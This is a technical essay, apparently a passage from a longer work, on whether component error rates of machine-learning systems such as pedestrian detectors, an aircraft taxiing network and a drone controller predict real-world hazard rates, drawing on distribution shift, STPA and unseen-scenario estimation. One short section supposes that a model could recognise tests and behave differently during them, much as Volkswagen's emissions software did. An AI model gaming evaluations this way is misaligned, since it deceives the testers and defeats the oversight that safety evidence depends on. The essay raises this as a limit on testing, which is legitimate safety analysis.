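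These theorems apply only when nobody has labels from service and nobody can justify an assumption about the shift, so they don't fully establish the estimation claim. Fencing a route or banning operation in snow is a way to make such an assumption true, which is how someone who holds the middle position would use the theorems. I would not read them as showing a flaw specific to software.

### How far accuracy has fallen in experiments

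Worst cases don't show what usually happens, so researchers have built new test sets and measured the change in accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. They took photographs from the same website and period, and the same kind of online workers checked the labels. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 points lower. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while sampling error was only about one point. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which suggests that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old test. If so, the bound above implies that the two distributions were at least about 0.1 apart.

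*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images by how many workers agreed with the label. With only about ten workers per image, some confusing photographs scored well by luck, and more of these entered the new set because its candidates included more confusing photographs. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The classifiers therefore handled new images better than the original drop suggested, but noise in a quality check had moved the measured error rate by about eight points, even in a careful replication.

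Recht and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best classifier lost the least accuracy, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%. For a hazard rate, however, the relevant measure is the factor by which errors increase. The best classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest classifier's less than doubled.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers larger shifts in ten benchmarks based on real applications. The table shows four that test models on data from new sources, with the change in error rate calculated from the published accuracies.

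| Task | What was new | Accuracy on familiar sources | Accuracy on new sources | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 4.4 |
| Completing computer code | Code repository | 75.4% | 67.9% | 1.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% | 1.4 |
| Identifying genetic changes in cells | Experimental batch | 39.8% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

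The tumour classifier had the lowest error rate and the largest multiple. This is partly arithmetic, since an error rate of 60% can't double. None of these models had an error rate close to 0.0002, so the experiments don't show what multiple to expect at that rate, but they give no reason to assume a small one.

Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy dropped, but they also list shifts that caused no drop, including one between locations in driving images. A new street therefore won't necessarily make the shuttle's detector less accurate. In several of the benchmarks, models that had also trained on data from the new sources did well on those sources, so the new cases were not simply harder. Developers can use such a comparison to decide what data to collect, and this counts against the usefulness claim. Every figure in the table is a counted rate, which also weakens the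 existence claim.

Even a slight change to a question can affect whether today's strongest models answer it correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

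These are not error rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. Compounding also explains much of the fall, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. But judging a controller that must answer correctly many times in a row requires the rate for the whole series, which a single-try score doesn't provide. This supports the estimation claim against anyone who relies on the single-try score, though Kelly and colleagues answered it for their own questions by measuring consistency directly.

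### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelling inputs from service is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence. If a detector errs on 2% of test images, they find the confidence level that 2% of those images fall below. If 5% of the images in service fall below the same level, they estimate an error rate of 5%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method will miss errors that the model makes confidently, and Garg and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees it will fail on some shifts in the inputs.

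*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the predictions of the model under test with those of a large model trained on images and text from many sources, then uses the result in place of the missing labels. Across 18 settings, its performance estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method and about 8.5 for the method of Garg and colleagues.

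No method was best in every setting, and the new one was best in six of the 18. On handwritten digits its estimate was off by 12.42 points, while averaging the model's confidence was off by only 1.97. When Li and colleagues replaced the second model's output with random numbers, the new method's average error rose only to 8.10 points. Much of its accuracy must therefore come from something other than the information in the second model's output.

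An estimation error of 6.53 percentage points is more than 300 times the shuttle's measured error rate of 0.0002. Estimates this rough might reveal a drop as large as the tumour classifier's 23 points, but they can't confirm that a rare error is still rare. For error rates as low as safety requires, this evidence favours the estimation claim.

### Guarantees that assume a limit on the shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "person or cyclist", instead of a single answer. Developers use labelled calibration data to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, $1 - \alpha$. The guarantee holds however the model works, but only if the calibration data and the data met in service come from the same distribution.

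*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a solver can stop searching, shows how much a change in the inputs can weaken the guarantee. If the total variation distance between the original and changed distributions is at most $\rho$, the guaranteed probability falls from $1 - \alpha$ to $1 - \alpha - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, a 95% guarantee becomes 94%, which hardly matters, but a 99.98% guarantee becomes 98.98%, which raises the permitted error rate about fiftyfold.

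*C-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, derives the same kind of lower limit on coverage and tests it. After calibration on school mathematics problems, coverage stayed well above this limit even on graduate-level science questions. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. The two sets of questions have so little in common that their distributions are probably almost as far apart as possible, which would put the true limit near zero.

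Other guarantees limit how far each case can move rather than how many can be new. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes the shift stays within a fixed radius and adds that radius to the threshold. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) also assumes the model's scores change smoothly with the input. This could suit gradual changes such as a slowly fading camera. But *CalPro* (2026), which predicts protein structures, calls the usual smoothness arguments "vacuous for deep networks". A deep network's score can change so sharply that the resulting limit excludes nothing.

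All of these results require someone to supply the size of the shift. They fit the middle position well because they specify exactly what limit an operator would have to enforce, but they don't show how the operator could know that the limit holds.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and auditing the detector

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs could help enforce such a limit. Suppose again that one pedestrian in a hundred is of a kind missing from the test, and that the shuttle stops safely whenever its monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar pedestrians, only about 1 in 2,000 of the pedestrians left to the detector are unfamiliar, and the worst possible error rate for the pedestrians left to it falls from 0.0102 to about 0.0007. If the monitor also raises a false alarm for 1% of familiar pedestrians, the shuttle will stop needlessly about once every five hours.

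The 95% figure is the weak point. Many monitors rely on the model's own confidence or on disagreement among several models. Li and colleagues note that under distribution shift, confidence can stop tracking accuracy, and models can agree more even while their answers are consistently wrong. The National Academies also warn that developers can measure the 95% only on novelties they already know about. Detecting a change across thousands of inputs may be easier than judging each one, but Garg and colleagues describe even that as difficult. No monitor of inputs would detect the new rule about cyclists.

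Labels collected in service avoid the impossibility results. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that a labelled audit provides what old labels and new inputs can't. The number of labels the audit needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about four times as many labels.

By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 0.0002 for the shuttle would take roughly 15,000 pedestrians without a miss, or 750 hours of service at 20 crossings an hour. Detecting a rise to 0.0102 would be far quicker, since an audit of 300 pedestrians, or 15 hours of service, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The auditors would need an independent way to find the people the detector missed, such as a laser scanner or staff who review the recordings. The estimation claim is therefore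 too strong where such audits are possible. However, an audit's results apply only to the period it covers, and the shuttle has to carry passengers, or at least drive the route, while the auditors collect the evidence.

### Models that can recognise a test

A more capable model could also undermine testing by behaving differently when it detects a test. Hand-written software in some Volkswagen diesel cars has already done this. It detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

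If a model can distinguish tests from real use 90% of the time in a balanced sample, the two distributions are at least 0.8 apart, and the bound allows almost any error rate in service. A larger test doesn't help if every case contains the same signs that it is a test. The measured rate is then an accurate estimate of how the model behaves in tests, which supports the estimation claim but not the existence claim. Testers can remove some of the signs by replaying recordings from real service, at least for a component that only classifies its inputs.

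## Whether component errors predict unsafe control actions

Even if a measured error rate stays the same in service, it is only one factor in the hazard rate. The shuttle formula multiplies it by $u_c$, the chance that an error becomes an unsafe control action. Most of the examples so far have used one in ten for $u_c$. Its value depends on the whole vehicle, so testing on a set of labelled images can't determine it.

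### Harmless errors and dangerous correct outputs

Detectors make many errors that have no effect on driving. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that a self-driving car must detect the vehicles that matter to its planned path, but missing an irrelevant one does no harm. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, give the example of a group of pedestrians waiting at a crossing, where the car will stop if it detects any of them. Suppose there are five people and the detector misses each one independently 10% of the time. It will miss at least one 41% of the time, but all five only once in 100,000 times.

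Some researchers therefore weight errors by how much danger they could cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a score based on whether and how soon a detector finds potentially dangerous objects. Recall (the share of objects found) was higher in one group of results than in another, at 0.50 compared with 0.35, but the safety score was lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.58. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that also covers errors in detecting lanes. Both papers warn that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. Such scores can rank detectors, but they aren't probabilities, so engineers can't use them as $u_c$.

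A correct detection doesn't guarantee a safe action, because the controller may still brake too gently or too late. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models a car on a German motorway, where traffic recordings showed a hazard, such as closing quickly on the car ahead, about every 18 seconds. If the car has an accident in only one in a million of the hazards it perceives correctly, its probability of at least one accident in 9,100 hours is still above 80%, because it meets so many hazards. The paper also models a car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 but never has an accident when it perceives the hazard immediately. That car's probability of an accident is just under 2%.

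This comparison depends on an assumption about $u_c$. In the model, about one overlooked hazard in 10,000 ends in an accident. Popov and colleagues had no data for that figure, so they tried a few plausible values. With the values above, overlooked hazards cause a hundredth as many accidents as correctly perceived ones. If one overlooked hazard in ten ended in an accident, overlooked hazards would cause ten times as many accidents as correctly perceived ones. Without a good estimate of $u_c$, an engineer can't tell whether to work on the detector or the controller.

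### Ten missed frames in a row

A single missed frame rarely matters, because the camera takes another picture a fraction of a second later. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the shuttle fails to brake only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten frames in a given set of ten is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$.

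But the cause of a miss often lasts longer than one frame. A lamp post may hide the pedestrian, or the sun may shine into the lens. Suppose instead that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. The chance of missing all ten frames is then

$$0.01 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.004$$

or about 0.4%. The detector still misses 1% of all frames, provided that a miss follows a successful detection only about once in 1,000 frames. A test on separate images would give the two detectors the same error rate, although one is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely as the other to miss ten given frames. Over a crossing that lasts 100 frames, the detector with persistent misses has nearly a 4% chance of at least one run of ten.

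Real misses persist across frames. Popov and colleagues ran a standard detector for laser-scanner data on public driving recordings and found that the mean duration of a miss ranged from a handful of frames to about 50. If misses were independent from frame to frame, even a detector that missed half of all frames would average only two misses in a row.

In their accident model, however, the length of these misses made no visible difference. This seems to be because the model gives an overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident however long the car overlooks it. So the result isn't evidence that long misses are as safe as short ones.

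*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives limits on the probability that a detector misses an obstacle in every frame of an approach. If $p_j$ is the probability of a miss in frame $j$, the probability of a miss in every frame can't exceed the smallest $p_j$, however the misses are correlated. If misses tend to occur together, it also can't be less than the product of all the $p_j$. For the shuttle, the upper limit is 1% and the lower limit is $10^{-20}$.

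Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend using the upper limit to argue that a vehicle is safe, and the lower one to argue that it isn't. They illustrate this with a car that drives straight ahead and stops completely as soon as it detects an obstacle within a set distance. If the road has fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles in the last frame before braking becomes too late, the car will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km:

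$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5} \text{ per km}$$

This is true whatever the correlation. For a target ten times stricter, they calculate that engineers would need about 16,000 test frames and a survey of 26,500 km of road to reach about 90% confidence, if the true rates are half the permitted ones. Reaching the same confidence by driving would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

The upper limit does not account for the detector's repeated chances to detect the same obstacle. A detector that misses 1% of frames would count as missing 1% of pedestrians, which is far too many for the shuttle. Engineers who want to account for the repeated chances have to measure how long misses last. The example also treats needless braking as harmless, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

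### Working back from the vehicle's hazard to the detector

Salay and colleagues introduced the hazardous misperception pattern, which describes the perception errors, over a period of time, that would make a vehicle behave dangerously. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) extend the idea to errors in prediction and planning, and show how to derive the patterns. Like STPA analysts, they start from dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and work back through the software to the errors that could cause it.

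In one example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car is meant to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop five metres short. If something interrupts the braking, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, at up to 8 m/s². The equations of motion show how long the interruptions would have to last in total before they could cause a collision.

| Total interruption | Worst possible result |
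|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 seconds | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | Collision at up to 5.3 m/s |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | Collision at up to 7.8 m/s |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | Collision at up to 10.3 m/s |
| More than 3.57 seconds | Collision at up to 15 m/s, in the most severe injury class |

Next, Czarnecki and Kuwajima identify which errors could interrupt the braking. The planning software stops braking when the tracker reports a clear road, which happens only after the detector has missed the stopped vehicle for several frames in a row. The approach takes at most 150 frames at ten frames a second, and fewer than 19 missed detections can't cause a collision.

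They tested the method on real driving software in a simulator. Given the software's timings, the method predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They then made the detector miss the stopped vehicle for a fixed number of consecutive frames at the worst moment, and ran each case 100 times. The car never collided with 23 missed frames, but it collided in 17% of runs with 24 and in all runs with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because they assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the obstacle.

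A single value for $u_c$, such as one in ten, describes this system poorly because the chance that a miss leads to a collision is close to zero for up to 23 missed frames and close to one for 27 or more. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames, the longest a normal approach takes in the simulation. Testers can count how often this pattern occurs in recordings of whole approaches. Each approach is then one trial, which fits the Bernoulli conditions better than treating each frame as a trial.

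The limit also shows that detectors with the same frame-by-frame miss rate can produce the pattern at very different rates. A detector that misses 1% of frames independently would produce it less than once in $10^{32}$ approaches. If the miss rate is still 1% but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the detector would produce it at least once in about 270 approaches.

This is good evidence against the estimation claim for hazards that engineers have already identified, because they can replace a guess about $u_c$ with a count. But the count applies only to one scenario and one version of the software. If a programmer shortened the tracker's memory, fewer missed frames would be enough to cause a collision, even if the detector's error rate stayed the same. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have applied the method to six scenarios. They write that working back through the software isn't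 possible if the system consists mainly of neural networks, because engineers can't interpret the signals that pass between the networks.

### Turning a confusion matrix into a failure probability

A second method works forwards, from the detector's errors to the vehicle's behaviour. It starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier gives each possible answer for each true class. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right.

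They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives a probability. For example, the probability that TaxiNet classifies an aircraft heading straight as heading left is 2,139/7,035, or about 0.30. A model of the whole system uses these probabilities in place of the camera and the network, and combines them with the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves. The model is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates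 the probability that the aircraft will go more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. At the first step, there is a 27% chance that a misreading makes the controller turn right, usually because TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is heading left. That turn leaves the aircraft right of centre and heading right. At the second step, there is a 3.7% chance that another misreading makes the controller turn right again, which the model counts as turning too far. The chance of both is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Continuing to a third step gives a 1.7% chance of turning too far and a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway.

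TaxiNet misreads the heading in 30% of the test images, but most of its errors do no harm within three steps. Nearly all the excessive turns are to the right, because TaxiNet recognises 96% of left headings but only 52% of right ones. A developer could use this difference, which the overall error rate does not show, to decide which images to collect.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects an image and takes another when the network's internal activity suggests a mistake. The check rejects 18% of images, and the rate at which the network misreads heading falls from 30% to 24% on the rest. Under the published model, the three-step chance of turning too far falls from 1.7% to 0.8%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway from 0.9% to 0.4%. Reducing heading errors by a fifth therefore halves the chance of each failure, which a fixed $u_c$ would not predict.

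These results assume that each misreading is independent of earlier ones, apart from the effect of the aircraft's position and heading. If the glare that caused the first mistake also caused the second, the two-step probability could be as high as 3.7% instead of 1%. The results for the check depend even more on this assumption. The system aborts after rejecting ten images in a row, and in the model, the chance of this is about 3 in 100 million at each reading. But a picture taken a moment later will usually show the same glare. If one rejection always led to nine more, the system would abort at 18% of readings.

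Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the test images are representative and that the distribution of images doesn't change. They also tried to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but the software couldn't handle more than four time steps within two hours. To get that far, they had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the test, such as reading a left heading as right. By the rule of three, a mistake that didn't occur in 2,101 images could still have a probability as high as about 1 in 700.

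Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the same kind of calculation for a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. For each object that the detector might report, their algorithm looks up how the controller would change the car's position and speed. It then adds the probability of that report to the probability of that change.

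They found that maximising recall for pedestrians isn't always the best way to meet the requirements. One reason is that a detector adjusted to miss fewer people usually reports more people who aren't there. The car then fails to stop for pedestrians less often but stops unnecessarily more often, and both are unsafe control actions in STPA's terms.

The 2023 paper makes two changes to the confusion matrix. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances, since detectors do worse on distant objects. It also counts whether the detector found any pedestrian in that range, instead of counting each person. Badithela and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on street scenes from the public nuScenes dataset, and found that the new matrices gave a less pessimistic estimate of the car's safety. They assume that only the car moves, which makes independent errors especially hard to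 believe, because consecutive pictures of a motionless pedestrian look very similar.

*Pacti* (2023) describes software that can run this analysis in reverse. An engineer specifies the minimum probability that the whole system meets its requirements, and the software calculates limits on the detector's confusion matrix. A supplier could then check a detector against those limits without access to the rest of the car. But if the limits are calculated for independent errors, a detector could meet them and still miss the same pedestrian in every frame.

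### Controllers that choose their own inputs

A controller's actions affect its later inputs. If the aircraft drifts left, for example, the camera then photographs the taxiway from the left. TaxiNet classifies the aircraft's position correctly in 84% of images taken from the centre line, but in only 37% of those from slightly left and 25% from far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data came mainly from aircraft that followed the centre line. Weather and repaving also change a controller's inputs, but here the controller's own error causes the change and makes further errors more likely.

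Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for controllers that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose that the controller makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert would have reached. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it then makes a mistake at every remaining step. A first mistake at the start of a trip of $T$ steps costs $T$ mistaken steps, one at the second step costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number is at most

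$$e\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to $eT^2$. If the controller makes a mistake on 1 step in 10,000 and a trip has 1,000 steps, the simple estimate is $eT$, or 0.1 mistaken steps per trip. The worst case is 50. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first figure but quadruples the second.

A controller that can recover from mistakes does much better. If it always returns to familiar situations within ten steps of a mistake, the expected number of mistakes is at most about one per trip. Developers can encourage recovery by letting the controller drive during training and asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached.

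In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that imitation can avoid the quadratic growth under some conditions, including a limit on the total penalty a trip can incur. In 2025, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie studied continuous actions, such as steering angles, with a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert. They proved that the imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the trip, even if the physical system naturally damps out disturbances.

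An error rate from recorded expert driving therefore doesn't determine how often a controller will act unsafely over a whole trip, even if the streets and the weather stay the same. This supports the estimation claim for tests on recordings. A confusion matrix with a separate row for each position can account for some of the feedback, but it needs enough images from the positions the vehicle should avoid. Only 398 of the 11,108 TaxiNet images came from far left of the centre line. Another option is to let the controller drive and count the failures.

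### Failure rates for a learned drone pilot

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, combine that kind of test with STPA. They study a drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its controller is a single neural network trained by trial and error for 20 million simulated steps. Because they can't divide the network into parts with separate functions, they divide the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then list unsafe control actions for each stage and vary the conditions to see when the drone fails.

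The unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance follow STPA's usual four types, such as not avoiding an obstacle, or avoiding it too late or too weakly. The drone had to fly past a single tree in five levels of simulated wind, with 20 flights at each level. The published success rates imply wide 95% confidence intervals for the probability of failure, shown in the last column.

| Wind speed | Successful flights | 95% interval for the failure probability |
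|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 0% to 17% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0% to 17% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 23% to 68% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 36% to 81% |

The drone clearly does worse in 9 m/s wind than in 4.5 m/s wind, but the difference between 9 and 18 m/s could easily be due to chance. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This seems too generous, because the drone failed once in 20 flights at that wind speed, and the true failure probability could be as high as one in four.

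A flight could also succeed without being safe. Senczyszyn and colleagues define coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard. In still air the drone reached its target on all 20 flights, but it came closer than that to the tree. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how likely the drone was to avoid a hazard. The researchers don't report how often the drone came too close, and they don't count how often each unsafe control action occurred. They examined the flight paths and attributed most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong.

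As published, RL-STPA ranks weaknesses but does not assign probabilities to STPA's findings. The ranking was still useful because it led the team to plan extra training at each wind level and a larger penalty for flying close to obstacles, though they have not yet published the results. The team needed measurements to find out what to fix, which counts against the usefulness claim.

The method could also produce probabilities. The simulator already records the drone's distance from each obstacle, so the team could run many more flights and count every approach within 0.25 metres. To support a hazard probability below 1 in 1,000 in light wind, they would need about 3,000 flights with no such approach. The result would apply to the simulated drone, but Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that real flights may reveal failures their simulation can't reproduce.

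## Whether the contexts can be listed or the unseen ones bounded

The drone team tested wind because somebody had thought of it. In the shuttle formula, the term $s_0 e_0 u_0$ covers the conditions nobody thought of. Their share of the demands, $s_0$, was assumed to be 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. To improve on that assumption, engineers can try to list every context or estimate how much the list leaves out.

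### Listing the contexts for a train door

John Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) gives a procedure for listing contexts. An unsafe control action has four parts: a controller, a command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and a context. The context is a set of variables, each with a value, such as a train's motion with the value "moving" or "stopped".

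The analyst derives the variables from the hazards. For an automatic train door, one hazard is that the doors close on a person, so the analyst needs a variable for whether somebody is in the doorway. Other hazards are that the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that passengers are trapped in an emergency. The table summarizes Thomas's results for the command to open the doors.

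| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Only if late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only with a person in the doorway |

The second row holds only if passengers can escape into the next carriage. Otherwise, opening the doors and keeping them shut would both be hazardous. Software can detect such conflicts, but the designers have to resolve them.

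Software can also generate every combination of values, leaving engineers to delete the harmless ones. Thomas writes that they never need to add any, because the generated list is a "superset" of the hazardous control actions. This is true only for the variables and values that the analyst chose. If nobody considered passengers falling between the train and a curved platform, the table would have no column for the width of the gap, so no combination would include it.

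Suppose that a camera and a learned detector replace the sensor in the doorway. Thomas's table stays the same size, because somebody is still either in the doorway or not. But the detector's output depends on the light, the crowd, people's clothes, dirt on the lens and much else. Ten such factors with four values each make $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations for every row of the table. If testers took 10,000 images, more than 99% of these combinations would have no image. Listing every possible image is also infeasible, since the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits.

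### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Yang, Di and colleagues describe the four resulting areas in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
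|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The shuttle formula's sum over listed contexts covers area 2, and its last term covers area 3. The standard asks developers to reduce the risk from both to an acceptable level. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, and developers must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. The standard therefore requires statistical evidence about the hazards that Leveson considers hardest to quantify.

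Nobody can remove every scenario from area 3. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that a new type of scenario can always be found in the real world. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) similarly concludes that a vehicle's designers can never completely disregard unknown unknowns in an open environment. But unknown scenarios could be very rare. Botanists may go on finding new species in a forest for decades, even though nearly every plant they come across belongs to a known species.

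### Estimating the unseen share

In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the unseen share, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the number of observations.

If one observation were removed from the sample and then met as if for the first time, its type would be new only if that type had appeared exactly once in the sample. The fraction of observations whose type appeared exactly once is therefore a good guide to how likely the next observation is to be of a new type.

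The algebra is short. Let type $x$ have probability $p_x$, and let the sample contain $n$ independent demands. The sample misses type $x$ with probability $(1-p_x)^n$. The expected total probability of all the missing types, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n$$

Type $x$ appears exactly once with probability $n p_x (1-p_x)^{n-1}$, since any of the $n$ demands could be the one. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear once, then

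$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, $f_1/n$ is slightly too high, but by no more than $1/n$.

Suppose the shuttle runs for 500 hours with a safety driver and meets 10,000 crossing pedestrians. Staff sort the crossings into types using criteria they agreed on beforehand, such as who is crossing, what they are carrying and what partly hides them. Developers then add every observed type to their test set. If 20 types appeared exactly once, an estimated 20/10,000, or 0.002, of crossings belong to types still missing from the test set.

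That is about ten times the shuttle's measured error rate of 0.000195, an average over a test set in which 5% of the pedestrians crossed at night. If the detector misses one in ten people of the unseen types, those misses add 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 errors per crossing, which doubles the total. If it misses half of them, the total is about six times the measured rate.

The error probability $e_0$ is a guess in both cases, but the singletons (the types seen once) can help here too. By the same reasoning as before, the number of singletons that the detector missed, divided by $n$, estimates the product $s_0 e_0$. If it missed 2 of the 20, the estimate is 0.0002. With only two misses, the true value could be from about 0.00002 to 0.0007. Developers also have to score the detector on those 20 people before they train it on them.

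Adding this term makes sense only if the developers built the test set from a list of contexts. If they had instead counted every miss in a random sample of crossings from the operational profile, their error rate would already include, on average, errors on rare types in proportion to how often those types occur, and adding the term would count those errors twice.

The estimate of the unseen share is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a formula for the expected squared error. When most types are rare, its square root is roughly $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen twice. With 20 singletons and 10 types seen twice, this root is about 0.0006, so the unseen share probably lies between 0.0008 and 0.0032.

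### What the estimate assumes and omits

The calculation assumes that the distribution stays fixed. If all 500 hours fell in summer, people wrapped up against snow would not appear even as singletons. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. The operator can still check the estimate against new crossings. If the unseen share is 0.002, about two of the next 1,000 crossings should be of a new type, and if staff logged ten, the distribution would probably have changed.

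The estimate also assumes that demands are independent and that everyone agrees on the types. It is zero if the only type is "pedestrian", and 1 if every image is its own type, because all 10,000 are then singletons. A sensible type is narrow enough that the detector performs about equally well throughout it, but drawing those boundaries requires knowing what affects the detector.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how much the definitions of the types matter. They extend the idea from types never seen to types seen fewer than some minimum number of times, and apply it to wearable motion sensors. In one dataset, they started with 14 activities, such as walking. Splitting these by sensor tilt gave 44 observed types, and splitting them again by movement intensity gave 78. Each split increased the share of the data in poorly covered types. With still finer definitions,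 about 95% of the probability lay in types seen fewer than five times. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

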